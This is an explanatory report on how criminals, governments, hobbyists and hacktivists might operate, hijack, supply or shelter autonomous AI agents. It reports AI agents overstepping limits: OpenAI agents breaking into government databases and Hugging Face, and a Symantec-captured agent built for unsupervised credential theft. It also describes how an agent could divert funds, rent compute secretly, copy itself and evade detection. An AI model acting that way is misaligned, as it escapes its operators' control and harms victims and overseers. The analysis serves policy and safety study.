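# Criminals, hobbyists and state-backed groups as users and allies of autonomous AI systems

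## Who might help an autonomous AI system, and what help means

An autonomous AI system is a computer program, with a language model at its core, that can plan and carry out a long series of actions with little or no human input. People can help such a system in different ways. A criminal may direct one, picking the victims, paying for the computing and keeping the proceeds. Another person may help keep a system running that nobody directs, for instance by paying the server bill after its owner has lost control of it. Journalists call both kinds of program "rogue", though the two cases have little else in common. Investigators have documented criminals who direct such systems. There is much less evidence of people keeping undirected systems running, and most of it is indirect.

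### AI agents and degrees of autonomy

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when software connects it to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. The operator, the person or group that runs the agent, writes a goal, and the software sends it to the model with a list of the tools. The model outputs a request to use one of them. The software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model outputs its next request. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished, or until the money or the permitted number of steps runs out. In larger systems, the software around the model, called an agent framework, splits the goal into tasks, gives them to several agents and keeps their results.

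*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US agencies for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA), defines agents similarly, as systems that "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal". The agencies write "SI agent", for "super intelligence", because a recent executive order told them to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The term doesn't indicate how capable an agent is.

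How much the program does unaided varies widely. A chatbot may answer a fraudster's question about the wording of an email and leave the rest to him. An agent may carry out a task he assigns, such as sorting stolen files, in a few dozen steps. Or he may state only an aim and let the agent choose the targets, the methods and the order of work.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed a finer scale, which rests on the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents inside companies, adopts it and describes the five roles briefly. An "operator" directs every action, and the agent acts on command. A "collaborator" plans and acts jointly with the agent. With a "consultant" the agent takes the lead but asks for expertise and preferences. An "approver" hears from it only when an action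 of some risky kind, specified beforehand, needs a go-ahead. The "observer" can watch and nothing more. (Their "operator" is narrower than the word's usual sense. Someone who sets a goal and then merely watches is still the agent's operator as security workers use the term.)

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and benchmarks, also separates the two. A weak agent can therefore act freely while a strong one needs permission at every step. This matters for crime because any operator who can tolerate an agent's mistakes can easily let it act without permission.

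The scale also doesn't measure who chose the goal. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an agent whose instructions allowed it up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval, including scanning for targets, stealing credentials and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. Its operators were close to pure observers on Feng and colleagues' scale, though they had chosen its purpose. However, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), Symantec captured the instructions with a honeypot, a decoy that imitates an unprotected AI service, and the decoy did not execute the agent's tools. The instructions are therefore good evidence of how much freedom the operators meant to give the agent, but poor evidence of how well it would have used that freedom.

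*Defining AI Agents* repeats a claim from 2025 that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. If "fully autonomous" means working through a long job without approval, Symantec's discovery makes that claim look out of date, at least for what people are trying to build. The claim holds up better if the term means that no person chose the agent's goal.

### Rogue agents

A rogue agent is an AI agent that acts outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to direct it. Symantec's agent does not fit this definition, because its instructions came from the people who ran it, but TechRadar called it rogue in the headline *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. Taken literally, the definition also covers an agent that a thief has seized, because the thief has no right to direct it. "Hijacked" is more exact for that case, because someone is still directing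 the agent.

Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, rejects the term “rogue” because he thinks AI cannot take independent actions and the term lets the company that ran the agent avoid responsibility. His example is a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents, unable to complete their assigned tasks, got into outside databases, some belonging to the Australian and US governments. He writes that no one appears to have restricted them from doing so.

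His warning about responsibility is fair, and it is compatible with the definition, because a company can lose control of an agent and still be responsible for the consequences. His point about restrictions is weaker. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies or controls, and they include implicit policies. A rule that agents should keep out of government databases would therefore count even if the company had never written it down.

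### Four kinds of actor

In security work, a threat actor is a person or group that carries out or attempts attacks. Criminal groups attack for money, through theft, fraud or extortion. Some have a fixed membership, while others rely on affiliates, who carry out attacks under the group's name or with its tools and usually take a share. Hobbyists and pranksters run AI agents out of curiosity, for fun or for an audience, and many of them would not expect to be listed as threat actors. Hacktivists break into computer systems for a political cause. Governments use their own intelligence services and armed forces, hire contractors, or knowingly tolerate outsiders whose targets suit them. "State-backed" covers all of these arrangements, although they differ widely in how much the government knows and decides.

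These labels describe what someone is doing at the time, and one person can fit several of them. A contractor might break into foreign networks for a ministry and sell some of that access after hours, using the same tools and laptop for both. A student might release an agent as a joke, find that it brings in money, and keep the money. Such people make attribution (finding out who is behind an attack) harder than a list of four kinds suggests. It is also risky to infer from someone's label what help they would give, since what they stand to gain or lose may change from one job to the next.

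### Five relations between people and agents

Anything these people might do with or for an agent falls into one of five relations. This classification is original to this report and follows no published standard. The examples are invented.

- Operating an agent for one's own ends. A fraud ring sets an agent to write to pensioners and gives it the bank account that is to receive their money.
- Releasing an agent and ceasing to supervise it. A student tells an agent to make itself famous, loads a prepaid account for it and never logs in again.
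- Hijacking an agent that others run. A thief hides instructions in an invoice, and the bookkeeping agent that reads it sends him the firm's customer list.
- Supplying compute, money, credentials or labour. A dealer sells a stolen cloud account to a buyer who, unknown to him, is an agent.
- Sheltering a rogue agent knowingly. A technician finds an ownerless agent on a university server that is due for wiping, and copies it to a machine in his flat.

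Hijacking belongs on the list because it lets an attacker use an agent that somebody else built and pays for, though it hardly helps the agent.

The broadest kind of help is supplying what an AI system needs, such as compute, the processing power on which a model runs, and credentials, the passwords and keys that open accounts. An agent may need little of either. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, points out that such an agent would not have to steal a copy of its own model. Continued access through one or more commercial providers would be enough, and a customer can currently get that under a pseudonym. If this is right, a working login might be the decisive thing a helper supplies.

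A person helps an AI agent by choosing to provide something it needs, even if they don't know that an agent will receive it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers an agent that plans a crime, works out what human workers the plan requires and delegates the physical tasks to them. Someone who takes one of these jobs, such as collecting a parcel, supplies labour to the agent whether or not they know who placed the order. The owners of the AI services that Symantec's agent was built to exploit would not be helping in this sense, because the agent would use their machines for compute without asking them.

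Sheltering requires knowledge, so a hosting company that has not noticed what one of its customers is running is not sheltering an agent, unlike the technician in the example. Once the technician starts giving the agent his own goals and it pursues them, he is operating it rather than sheltering it. If the agent relies on a commercial model, the provider can close the account. If it uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, no company can cut it off, and the technician needs only his machine and electricity.

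### Misuse and loss of control

A person who operates an agent to commit crimes is misusing it. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish malicious use from loss of control by who the threat actor is. In malicious use, a human deliberately directs the AI as a tool, whereas in loss of control the AI acts outside human direction and is itself the threat actor, so far as the phrase applies. They borrow the vocabulary of threat analysts because it is useful, and do not attribute human intentions to machines. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, also separates the two. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it gives malicious use its own category and lists possible loss of control under malfunctions.

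Loss of control is harder to define than misuse. Bollinger and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's definition, under which systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". They also quote an interviewee who complained that the term is too broad because it covers both a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails and a system that resists shutdown and gathers resources across the world. They therefore treat loss of control as a matter of degree.

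Sheltering fits the strict formula awkwardly, because the technician who keeps the agent in his flat could unplug it. Neither the agent's owner nor the police can do so until they find the flat. Sheltering still involves loss of control, because the technician has neither the right to control the agent nor a duty to report it, and his goodwill towards it keeps it out of the hands of anyone who does.

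NIST, NSA and CISA use a test that is easier to apply. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it, and only uninstructed actions count as control incidents. Under this test, the fraud ring's agent causes no control incident as long as it does what the ring tells it. The hijacked bookkeeping agent usually doesn't cause one either, because the agencies count actions that result from an attacker's planted instructions as instructed. The student's abandoned agent is following his instruction as long as it pursues fame by means he would have expected, even though nobody is watching it. If it starts breaking into other people's accounts to become famous, that is a control incident.

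The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and evaluate agents. The test makes sense for them because an attacker's planted instruction and an agent's own departure from its task need different fixes. Victims may find it less useful. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves them dangerously exposed. A hospital with locked records has the same emergency whether someone told the agent to lock them or it acted on its own, but that difference determines whether investigators should look for a culprit or a fault.

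The distinction between using an agent and helping one also affects what an incident is evidence of. If investigators prove that a gang ran an agent against a hundred companies, they have shown that criminals will use agents as tools, and perhaps that the agents were good at the work. They have not shown that the gang would help an agent that nobody directs and that pays nobody. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes how OpenAI's models, during a test in July 2026, broke out and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The account includes stolen credentials but no human accomplice, so it is evidence that agents can act against their operators' wishes, but it also doesn't show that anyone would shelter such agents.

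Only capability can carry over from one case to the other. Symantec noted that the criminals' agent had built-in tools for finding more leaked keys and open AI services, so each break-in could provide resources for the next. An agent that had escaped its operators would need much the same abilities, so someone who built them for profit would unintentionally have made it easier for others to shelter such an agent.

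Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no real-world incident of the kind they model had been confirmed. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) wrote in October, after the Hugging Face attack, that AI systems had broken into other people's computers and out of their own confinement, but that full escape remained hypothetical. If he is right, people have had little to shelter, so the absence of known shelterers is weak evidence that they are unwilling. Even a real case might go unnoticed. Bollinger and colleagues found that outsiders can observe less of an agent as it moves from cloud services to a private machine, which is where a determined shelterer would put it.

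Different kinds of evidence therefore suit different questions. Analyzing incentives can show who would have a reason to help an agent, though people often don't act on such reasons. Cooperation between states, criminals and volunteers before AI agents existed suggests what forms that help might take. AI companies' reports on banned users show what people attempted with those companies' models, but almost nothing about anyone running an open-weight model at home. Investigators who examine attackers' servers and victims' networks can sometimes establish what an agent actually did. Underground markets show what is on offer and at what price, but don't prove that buyers use it. Hobbyists' projects are the best place to look for people who let agents run unsupervised with little to gain from it. Tests and accidents can indicate what an agent would still need from a human.

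## What each kind of actor would gain and lose

Criminals, governments and hobbyists hope to gain different things from using or helping an AI agent, and they fear different losses, so the same agent can benefit one and threaten another. What they gain also depends on whether the agent works for them. A gang that operates an agent receives the proceeds, while someone who helps an agent that nobody directs gets only what it pays them, or the satisfaction of having helped.

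### Criminals

A fraud or extortion gang has to pay people to write messages, sort stolen files and negotiate with victims. An agent that did part of this work would save wages. It could also deal with many victims at once and work through the night.

A March 2026 paper describes a possible future kind of AI system, the "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" (HACCA), that would plan and carry out a whole attack on a well-defended network over weeks or months without human supervision. At a minimum, a HACCA would match ten experienced hackers spending several months and up to a million dollars on one operation. That is roughly the level of the big ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files until the victims pay. The paper argues that ransomware groups, fraud rings and cryptocurrency thieves would want HACCAs as soon as the price fell, partly because an agent that steals money or mines cryptocurrency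 could cover its own computing bills.

The counterargument is that such an agent would make a bad partner. A gang leader can threaten a member or cut his share, but neither works on a program. The agent may attack a victim the leader would have left alone, such as a hospital in a country whose police will spend years investigating. If he loses control of it and it goes on earning money as instructed, it will compete with him for victims. Because it can finance itself, it won't stop when he stops paying. The March 2026 paper describes how an agent could divert part of its takings to its own accounts and rent computers without its operator's knowledge. To copy itself to them, it would also need its model's files, which it would have if the operator had supplied them or the model were open-weight.

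An invented example shows how close the decision can be. A fraud ring considers giving part of its work to an agent for a year. After running costs, the agent would save 50,000 dollars in wages and bring in 20,000 dollars of extra income. It would also raise the leader's chance of arrest by one percentage point, and he values the loss from an arrest (prison, seized money, the end of the business) at 2 million dollars. Finally, there is a 5% chance that he loses control of the agent, which would cost him 400,000 dollars. His expected net gain is

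70,000 − (0.01 × 2,000,000) − (0.05 × 400,000) = 30,000 dollars.

If the chance of losing control is 15%, the last term triples to 60,000 and he should expect to lose 10,000. He breaks even at 12.5%.

| Case | Gain | Expected cost of arrest | Expected cost of losing control | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of losing control | 70,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | +30,000 |
| 15% chance of losing control | 70,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 | −10,000 |
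| 15% chance, and no extra risk of arrest | 70,000 | 0 | 60,000 | +10,000 |

In the last row, the leader lives where the police leave him alone, and an agent that was too dangerous for his counterpart elsewhere becomes worth having. The decision therefore depends a good deal on location, but even more on the chance of losing control, which nobody has measured for criminals' agents. A leader would learn this risk only slowly from experience. If the chance were 5% a year, nineteen rings in twenty would get through the first year without losing control and might conclude that there was no danger, although the chance of at least one loss of control over ten years is about 40%.

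The calculation also treats a small chance of ruin as if it were a regular expense. A leader who can't survive a loss of 400,000 dollars may sensibly refuse a 5% chance of it, while a reckless one may accept 20%. Both consider only their own losses. Damage that a runaway agent does to hospitals or pensioners matters to them only if it leads the police to them, so they will accept more risk than anyone else would want.

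Helping an agent that nobody directs is a much worse deal for him. It saves him no wages. If it paid him 20,000 dollars for the use of a bank account, the expected cost of arrest in the example would cancel the payment, even without counting any harm the agent might do him. This holds only for someone who takes on extra risk to help the agent. A dealer in stolen accounts who never asks who his customers are takes the same risk whether the buyer is a person or a program, so he has no reason to turn the program away.

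### Governments

The March 2026 paper predicts that governments will adopt HACCAs first, because they have the skills and the money. Preparation takes up most of the time in a cyber campaign, so a military with capable agents might launch on demand an attack that now takes months to prepare. Agents could also spy for long periods with little supervision, or wait inside an adversary's network until a crisis. North Korea, which stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, could use agents to steal more.

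Agents also appeal to governments because they offer deniability. Governments have long hired contractors and tolerated criminals partly so that they could disown them, and they could disown an agent in the same way. But every person who rents a server for an agent, or restarts it after a shutdown, leaves traces that investigators can follow. The March 2026 paper points out that a sponsor who fears attribution therefore has a reason to leave these jobs to the agent, even in an operation that people direct. Doing so would reduce the government's control over the agent.

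In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) think that geopolitics pushes states towards a particularly dangerous design of MAICA, a fully autonomous agent that plans and executes cyber operations for a state. They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed one. They thought separate AI tools could already do, or nearly do, every stage of an attack except the last, in which the system decides by itself how to achieve its aim, and that the remaining work was mostly to join the tools together.

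One motive they give is coercion. A state that can threaten another's electricity, fuel or water has leverage over it, so a military agent would probably specialise in such targets. The other is to build a "cyber dead hand", a term they adapt from nuclear strategy for an automated system that would strike back without human orders if an enemy had destroyed a state's leadership or cut the country off from the internet. They expect it to appeal especially to small powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind would lead states to field such agents before fully testing them.

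These motives can conflict. A dead hand, which retaliates after its government has been destroyed, deters only an enemy who knows about it, so its owner has to advertise it, while a deniable weapon has to stay secret. One agent can't easily do both against the same opponent. A dead hand is also an odd case of loss of control, because its builders want it to keep working when nobody can reach it. Under the test that NIST, NSA and CISA use, its retaliation would not count as a control incident if it followed the government's instructions, even though no one could call it off.

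States that use such agents also risk escalation and damage at home. The March 2026 paper considers an attack on military networks that accidentally reaches the systems through which a state commands its nuclear weapons, when there might be little time to explain the mistake. The paper leaves open how likely this is, and predicts that fear of escalation will continue to restrain governments. Stuxnet, a program that attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, spread to computers in several other countries, and an agent that copied itself from network to network could likewise reach its sponsor's own hospitals and power stations. This threat is a weaker restraint on countries that depend less on computers.

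The March 2026 paper lists several ways a government could lose control of its agents. An agent may pursue a goal its operators didn't intend, or many agents may interact in unforeseen ways. An adversary may also take over the channel through which an agent receives its orders and turn the agent against its owner. This last risk should worry governments most, because their adversaries employ specialists in such attacks. According to the paper, a lasting loss of control is unlikely with the first HACCAs, because an agent without an owner would have to support itself, resist shutdown and keep to its own objectives all at once.

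Dubber and Lazar are more alarmed. They argue that a robot tank that escapes its crew soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, while a program that copies itself to machines around the world has no such limit, and defenders could never be sure they had found every copy. They concede that running a large model across many distant machines is slow and difficult, but expect engineers to solve this within a few years.

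They also answer the objection that autonomous agents are too brittle to work. They argue that network traffic follows published rules, so an agent has far less to interpret on a network than on a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread worldwide in 2017 without any ability to adapt, did more than $14 billion of damage, so a program can be destructive without being clever. But a government sponsoring an agent needs to rely on it to hit only the intended target, and these two programs don't show that it could. If agents remain brittle, careful governments will have less reason to release them, and any that careless governments release will do more harm.

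Dubber and Lazar argue that copying a model's very large files would not necessarily give the agent away, because thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without timely detection. Their point is fair for poorly watched networks, but the March 2026 paper notes that huge files and heavy use of graphics processors would give defenders more to notice than ordinary malicious software does.

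For governments too, using an agent is a different choice from giving it away. Dubber and Lazar warn governments not to pass military agents to proxy groups, even for deniability, because such groups may lack the discipline and technical oversight to contain the agents. The March 2026 paper raises a similar concern about contractors, who might run an agent both for the ministry and for their own profit, with fewer safeguards than a government service would impose. Neither work cites a case of a government handing over an agent.

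### Hobbyists, pranksters and people with a cause

A hobbyist may release an agent out of curiosity, to impress people online or for fun. Unlike a criminal or a ministry, he doesn't need it to succeed, and a prankster may prefer an agent that fails in a funny way to one that works. He may need only a prepaid account and an evening's work. If he uses a pseudonym, he may also think he is very unlikely to be arrested.

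Hobbyists' motives give them much more reason to release an agent than to keep one running. Curiosity wears off, and an agent that runs for a year needs someone to pay its bills and move it when a provider closes the account. Hobbyists who want status need an audience, and some of the audience will report what they see. If they want an agent that no provider can switch off, their budgets limit them to a weaker model on their own machines.

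Someone who believes that deleting an AI system is like killing it might accept expense and legal risk that would deter a prankster, and would have a reason to keep accepting them. Such people are therefore the most likely to shelter an agent knowingly. But the belief doesn't commit them to supporting any particular agent, especially one that supports itself by stealing from people, and they could ask the developer to store the model safely instead of hiding a copy.

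Hacktivists, like criminals, have an incentive to save labour, but their goal is political success instead of income. The March 2026 paper suggests that they might automate data deletion, propaganda and floods of traffic that knock websites offline. A hacktivist group usually wants credit for its attacks, so it would also get the blame if its agent shut down the wrong organisation.

### When weaker actors could afford such agents

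These gains and losses change as agents become more capable and cheaper. The March 2026 paper's guess is that HACCAs could become feasible between 2028 and 2030, based on extending two trends. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, it was 6 hours 34 minutes on software tasks. The paper takes a month of work, about 192 hours, as a rough stand-in for a complete campaign. Reaching that horizon would take 4.9 more doublings, which at seven months each gives a date in the last quarter of 2028. The UK's AI Security Institute found a horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes on cyber tasks, probably in mid-2025, with a doubling time of about eight months. On that trend, reaching a month would take 7.2 doublings, which gives a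 date in the second quarter of 2030.

The paper calls this a sketch, and its assumptions are uncertain. If a campaign needs a six-month horizon, the dates move to between 2030 and early 2032. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for steps where one mistake exposes the attacker, and GPT-5.2's horizon at 80% reliability was only 55 minutes. But an attacker who can easily retry doesn't need a reliable agent.

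If a one-month horizon is the right test, the early end of the range now looks late. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that the tasks it used could not reliably measure longer horizons. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (June 2026) gave a doubling time of roughly four months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026 would reach a month of work in mid-2027, after 3.6 doublings. The same caveats apply to this estimate, which also starts from a single lower bound.

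Weaker actors would follow states, and how soon would depend on computing costs. The March 2026 paper estimates that the first HACCA would need tens to hundreds of data-centre graphics processors. If the model is very large, only the best-resourced state services could run it. If 50 to 200 processors are enough, or computing becomes much cheaper for criminals, crime syndicates could run it too. Costs have been falling fast. According to the paper, a single gaming graphics card can run models that match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, and open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by about three months. If both trends hold for cyberattack skills, which the paper doesn't assume, the gang in the worked example could get an agent good enough to be worth the risk soon after the ministries had theirs.

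### The chance that at least one actor helps

Most people have no reason to help an undirected agent, but an agent may need only one helper. Suppose that *n* people could help, and that each has the same probability *p* of doing so within a year. Each declines with probability 1 − *p*. If their choices are independent, all of them decline with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one helps is

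1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of 100,000 hobbyists has a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping an autonomous AI system, the chance that at least one helps is about 63%. If each of 10 governments has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance that at least one helps is about 10%. A large group of hobbyists can therefore be more likely to include a helper than a few governments, even when each government is a thousand times more likely to help than each hobbyist.

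The result depends on *p*, and both values here are invented. If each hobbyist has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping, it is practically certain that at least one will. If the chance is 1 in a million, the probability of a helper drops to about 10%, the same as for the governments. Observation could narrow this range only slowly. Even if it were known that none of the 100,000 had helped in a year, each could still have a chance of about 3 in 100,000, because at that rate about one year in twenty would pass without a helper by luck. In practice no one could be sure that none had helped, because an agent on a private machine is so hard to see.

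It is also unclear what kind of help *p* is the probability of. Lending an agent a laptop for an evening and hiding the agent for a year both count as help, but far fewer people would do the second. The formula also assumes that a working agent exists and reaches these people.

The assumption that hobbyists choose independently is also weak, because they read the same forums, download the same tools and hear about the same arrests. Suppose that in one year out of ten an easy tool for releasing agents becomes popular and each hobbyist's chance of helping is 1 in 10,000, while in other years nobody helps. The average chance per person is still 1 in 100,000, but the probability of at least one helper in a given year falls from 63% to about 10%, and about ten people help in the year the tool appears. Help is then rarer but more concentrated, which may be worse for those who have to respond.

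Governments watch one another even more closely. If each of ten governments has a 1 in 100 chance of acting first, the chance that at least one acts is about 10%. Imitation doesn't change that figure, but it does raise the number of governments that follow. A treaty or a shared scare could lower all ten governments' chances together.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, turned such incentives into a story. It branches off from *AI 2027*, an earlier and widely discussed scenario of rapid AI progress, and he wrote it to provoke debate. In his version an AI that can copy itself across cloud services appears in early 2026. The first wave of "rogue AIs" follows about six months later, when a developer releases a sufficiently capable open-weight model. Some people run it carelessly. Others send copies out on missions, usually with some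 cryptocurrency to start them off. By November 2026 about 100,000 copies are running, and he divides them into four categories by their goals:

- Earning money, 70%. Most pay into anonymous accounts that belong to the people or companies that launched them, while others spend everything on making more copies.
- Cyberwarfare, 20%. States launch these with their own resources, for propaganda, espionage and attacks on infrastructure, and value the chance to hide where they came from.
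- Miscellaneous goals, 7%. Their instructions range from helping as many people as possible to spreading a particular message or doing whatever they like.
- Destructive goals, 3%. Some come from malicious people, and others from curious ones who wanted to see what an AI would do if they told it to end humanity.

Ånestrand uses "rogue" broadly. He counts the money-makers as rogue because nobody can stop them, though most still follow the instructions of the people who launched them. The shares are his own estimates for the agents that survive, which may differ from those that people launch. An agent that earns money can buy more computing and multiply, so the first category would grow even if few people had started such agents. The last category is small partly because governments hunt those agents first.

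The story also gives a shrewd account of how a helper might reason. In 2027 a cloud provider notices that an advanced model is renting its machines. If it told the authorities, they would probably confiscate the model without compensation, so the provider, or a dishonest employee, copies the model's files and sells access to them. Many countries then make it a crime to pay or assist a rogue AI, while a few welcome the extra labour. Real governments that want companies to report such customers should compensate them for any losses that result.

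Ånestrand's timeline put the first wave in mid-2026, but the tens of thousands of self-copying agents it forecast had not appeared, as far as anybody knew, and Sourbut judged in October that full escape was still hypothetical. The real incidents of that summer started differently. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had not been sent out to make money or wage war. The closest real case to Ånestrand's largest category is the agent that Symantec captured, whose operators wanted it to earn money unsupervised. That gives some support to the motive he puts first, but his date was wrong, and there is no known population of such agents against which to check his shares.

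### The US–China incident channel

Governments might also conclude that they all lose if agents get out of control. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban on military agents would work, because such agents are cheap and deniable, and a state can't prove what it has without revealing methods that are useful only while secret. Dubber and Lazar prefer containment, which can work without a ban as long as rivals are willing to warn each other.

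Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which agree on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Xi also said that AI must always stay under human control.

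In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely reason for a warning would be an autonomous agent that got into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning.

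Washington and Beijing have a real but narrow shared interest. A Chinese expert cited by the newsletter aisafetychina warned that a malfunctioning AI system might look like a deliberate attack, and that attack capabilities might spread to people outside any government. Neither country would gain from a war that started by mistake, or from gangs with an intelligence service's tools. But each would gain from studying the other's best model. If an American company's agent escaped to a server in China, the Chinese government would have reason to stop the damage, and it would also have reason to keep the files, even after a telephone warning.

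The channel is weak evidence of what either government would do, because agreeing to it required little of them. Neither has to give up its own agents. The channel could even help with deniability, since a government that had deliberately released an agent might report the release as an accident, and the other side would struggle to prove otherwise. It also covers only two countries. In the invented calculation with ten governments, reducing two governments' chance of helping to zero lowers the chance that at least one helps from about 10% to 8%.

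Talks in November added some detail. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, while warning that their interests "will not always coincide". After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Taken literally, this would rule out a cyber dead hand, but it might still allow espionage and theft, which a government may not regard as major military actions. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* that when a reporter asked Trump what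 minimal safeguards would mean, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

Two days before that meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Staffing may determine whether the channel lasts. The two countries held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that it did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

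## How states, criminals and volunteers worked together before AI agents

Governments, criminals and volunteers cooperated on cyberattacks and sabotage long before AI agents could take part. Their arrangements differed in who gave the orders, who paid and what kept the parties together, which was usually money, fear, protection from the police or a shared cause. An AI agent doesn't respond to any of these as a person does, so some arrangements would carry over to agents much better than others.

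### Maurer's three relations between a state and its hackers

Cyber policy researcher Tim Maurer classified such arrangements in his book *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018). He studied "cyber proxies", intermediaries who carry out or directly contribute to an attack that benefits a government, which knowingly helps them or lets them go ahead. In *Projecting Power*, a review of the book, Mannan (2020) gives several reasons why governments use proxies. Some governments can't recruit enough skilled hackers of their own. Proxies are also cheaper than open conflict, easier to disown, and perhaps less likely to attack government agencies if they already work with the government.

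Maurer distinguished three relations by how much control the government keeps:

- Delegation. The government gives a proxy a task and supervises the work. The US military's Cyber Command vets the companies it hires, requires their staff to hold top-secret clearances and to work on site, and punishes breaches.
- Orchestration. The government supports a group that already shares its aims. Iran's Revolutionary Guard gave resources to hackers who had started out independently, for political reasons.
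- Sanctioning. The government knows what the hackers are doing and leaves them alone. In 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet-era statue against Russia's warnings, and a pro-Russian youth movement flooded Estonian websites with traffic, cutting people off from newspapers and bank accounts. The Russian government overlooked it.

"Sanctioning" here means permitting. *Cyber Proxies and Their Implications for Liberal Democracies* (Maurer, 2018) describes the same relationship as passive support, a term that is harder to misread.

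| Relation | Who commands | Who pays | What the sponsor can deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The government | The government, usually under a contract | Any link at all, until a contract or payment comes to light |
| Orchestration | The group, towards aims it shares with the government | Both, since the government adds money, tools or information | Having ordered a particular attack |
| Sanctioning | The group | The group, sometimes out of what it steals | Any part in the attack, though hardly all knowledge of it |

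These relationships fall on a spectrum, and a government's position on it can change. According to Maurer, China passively supported patriotic hackers until about 2003, moved towards orchestration over the next decade, and then tried to tighten its control.

Mannan thinks the concept of a proxy is too broad because it covers both Raytheon, an American defence contractor, and the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of young supporters of the Assad government who carried out attacks themselves. He also suspects that Russia orchestrates proxies as much as it tolerates them. Maurer acknowledges a similar disagreement about the attacks on Georgia during the 2008 war. Outsiders often can't tell whether a government kept silent or discreetly approved, and that uncertainty is much of the reason governments find proxies useful.

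Deniability doesn't last for ever, though. Maurer wrote in Good Authority, at about the time his book came out, that he thought the US government could usually identify an attacker eventually. The remaining questions were how long it would take and whether to publish the result.

### A contractor: i-Soon

In February 2024 an anonymous user posted more than 500 internal documents from the Chinese security company i-Soon on the code-sharing site GitHub. The security company Recorded Future (2024) considered them almost certainly genuine because two i-Soon employees had confirmed the leak to the Associated Press.

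The documents describe an ordinary-looking business. According to *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), an analysis by Germany's domestic intelligence service (BfV), i-Soon advertised teams of more than 70 people, divided into researchers, people who broke into networks and support staff. In an arrangement that fits delegation, a client specified the target, and the company then drew up a plan, put together a team, took the data and helped the client afterwards.

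Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, concluded from the chats of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, that the state directed some of the company's operations and was only a possible buyer in others. i-Soon sometimes broke into networks without an order, or took more than a contract covered, presumably to sell the surplus. In one chat, staff offered clients a sample of information about NATO's secretary general, but the clients weren't interested. The US Justice Department's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025) alleges that i-Soon sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of China's police and intelligence ministries. The company allegedly charged between 10,000 and 75,000 dollars for each email inbox and trained police employees to hack on their own. The accused remain at large, and no court has tested the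 allegations.

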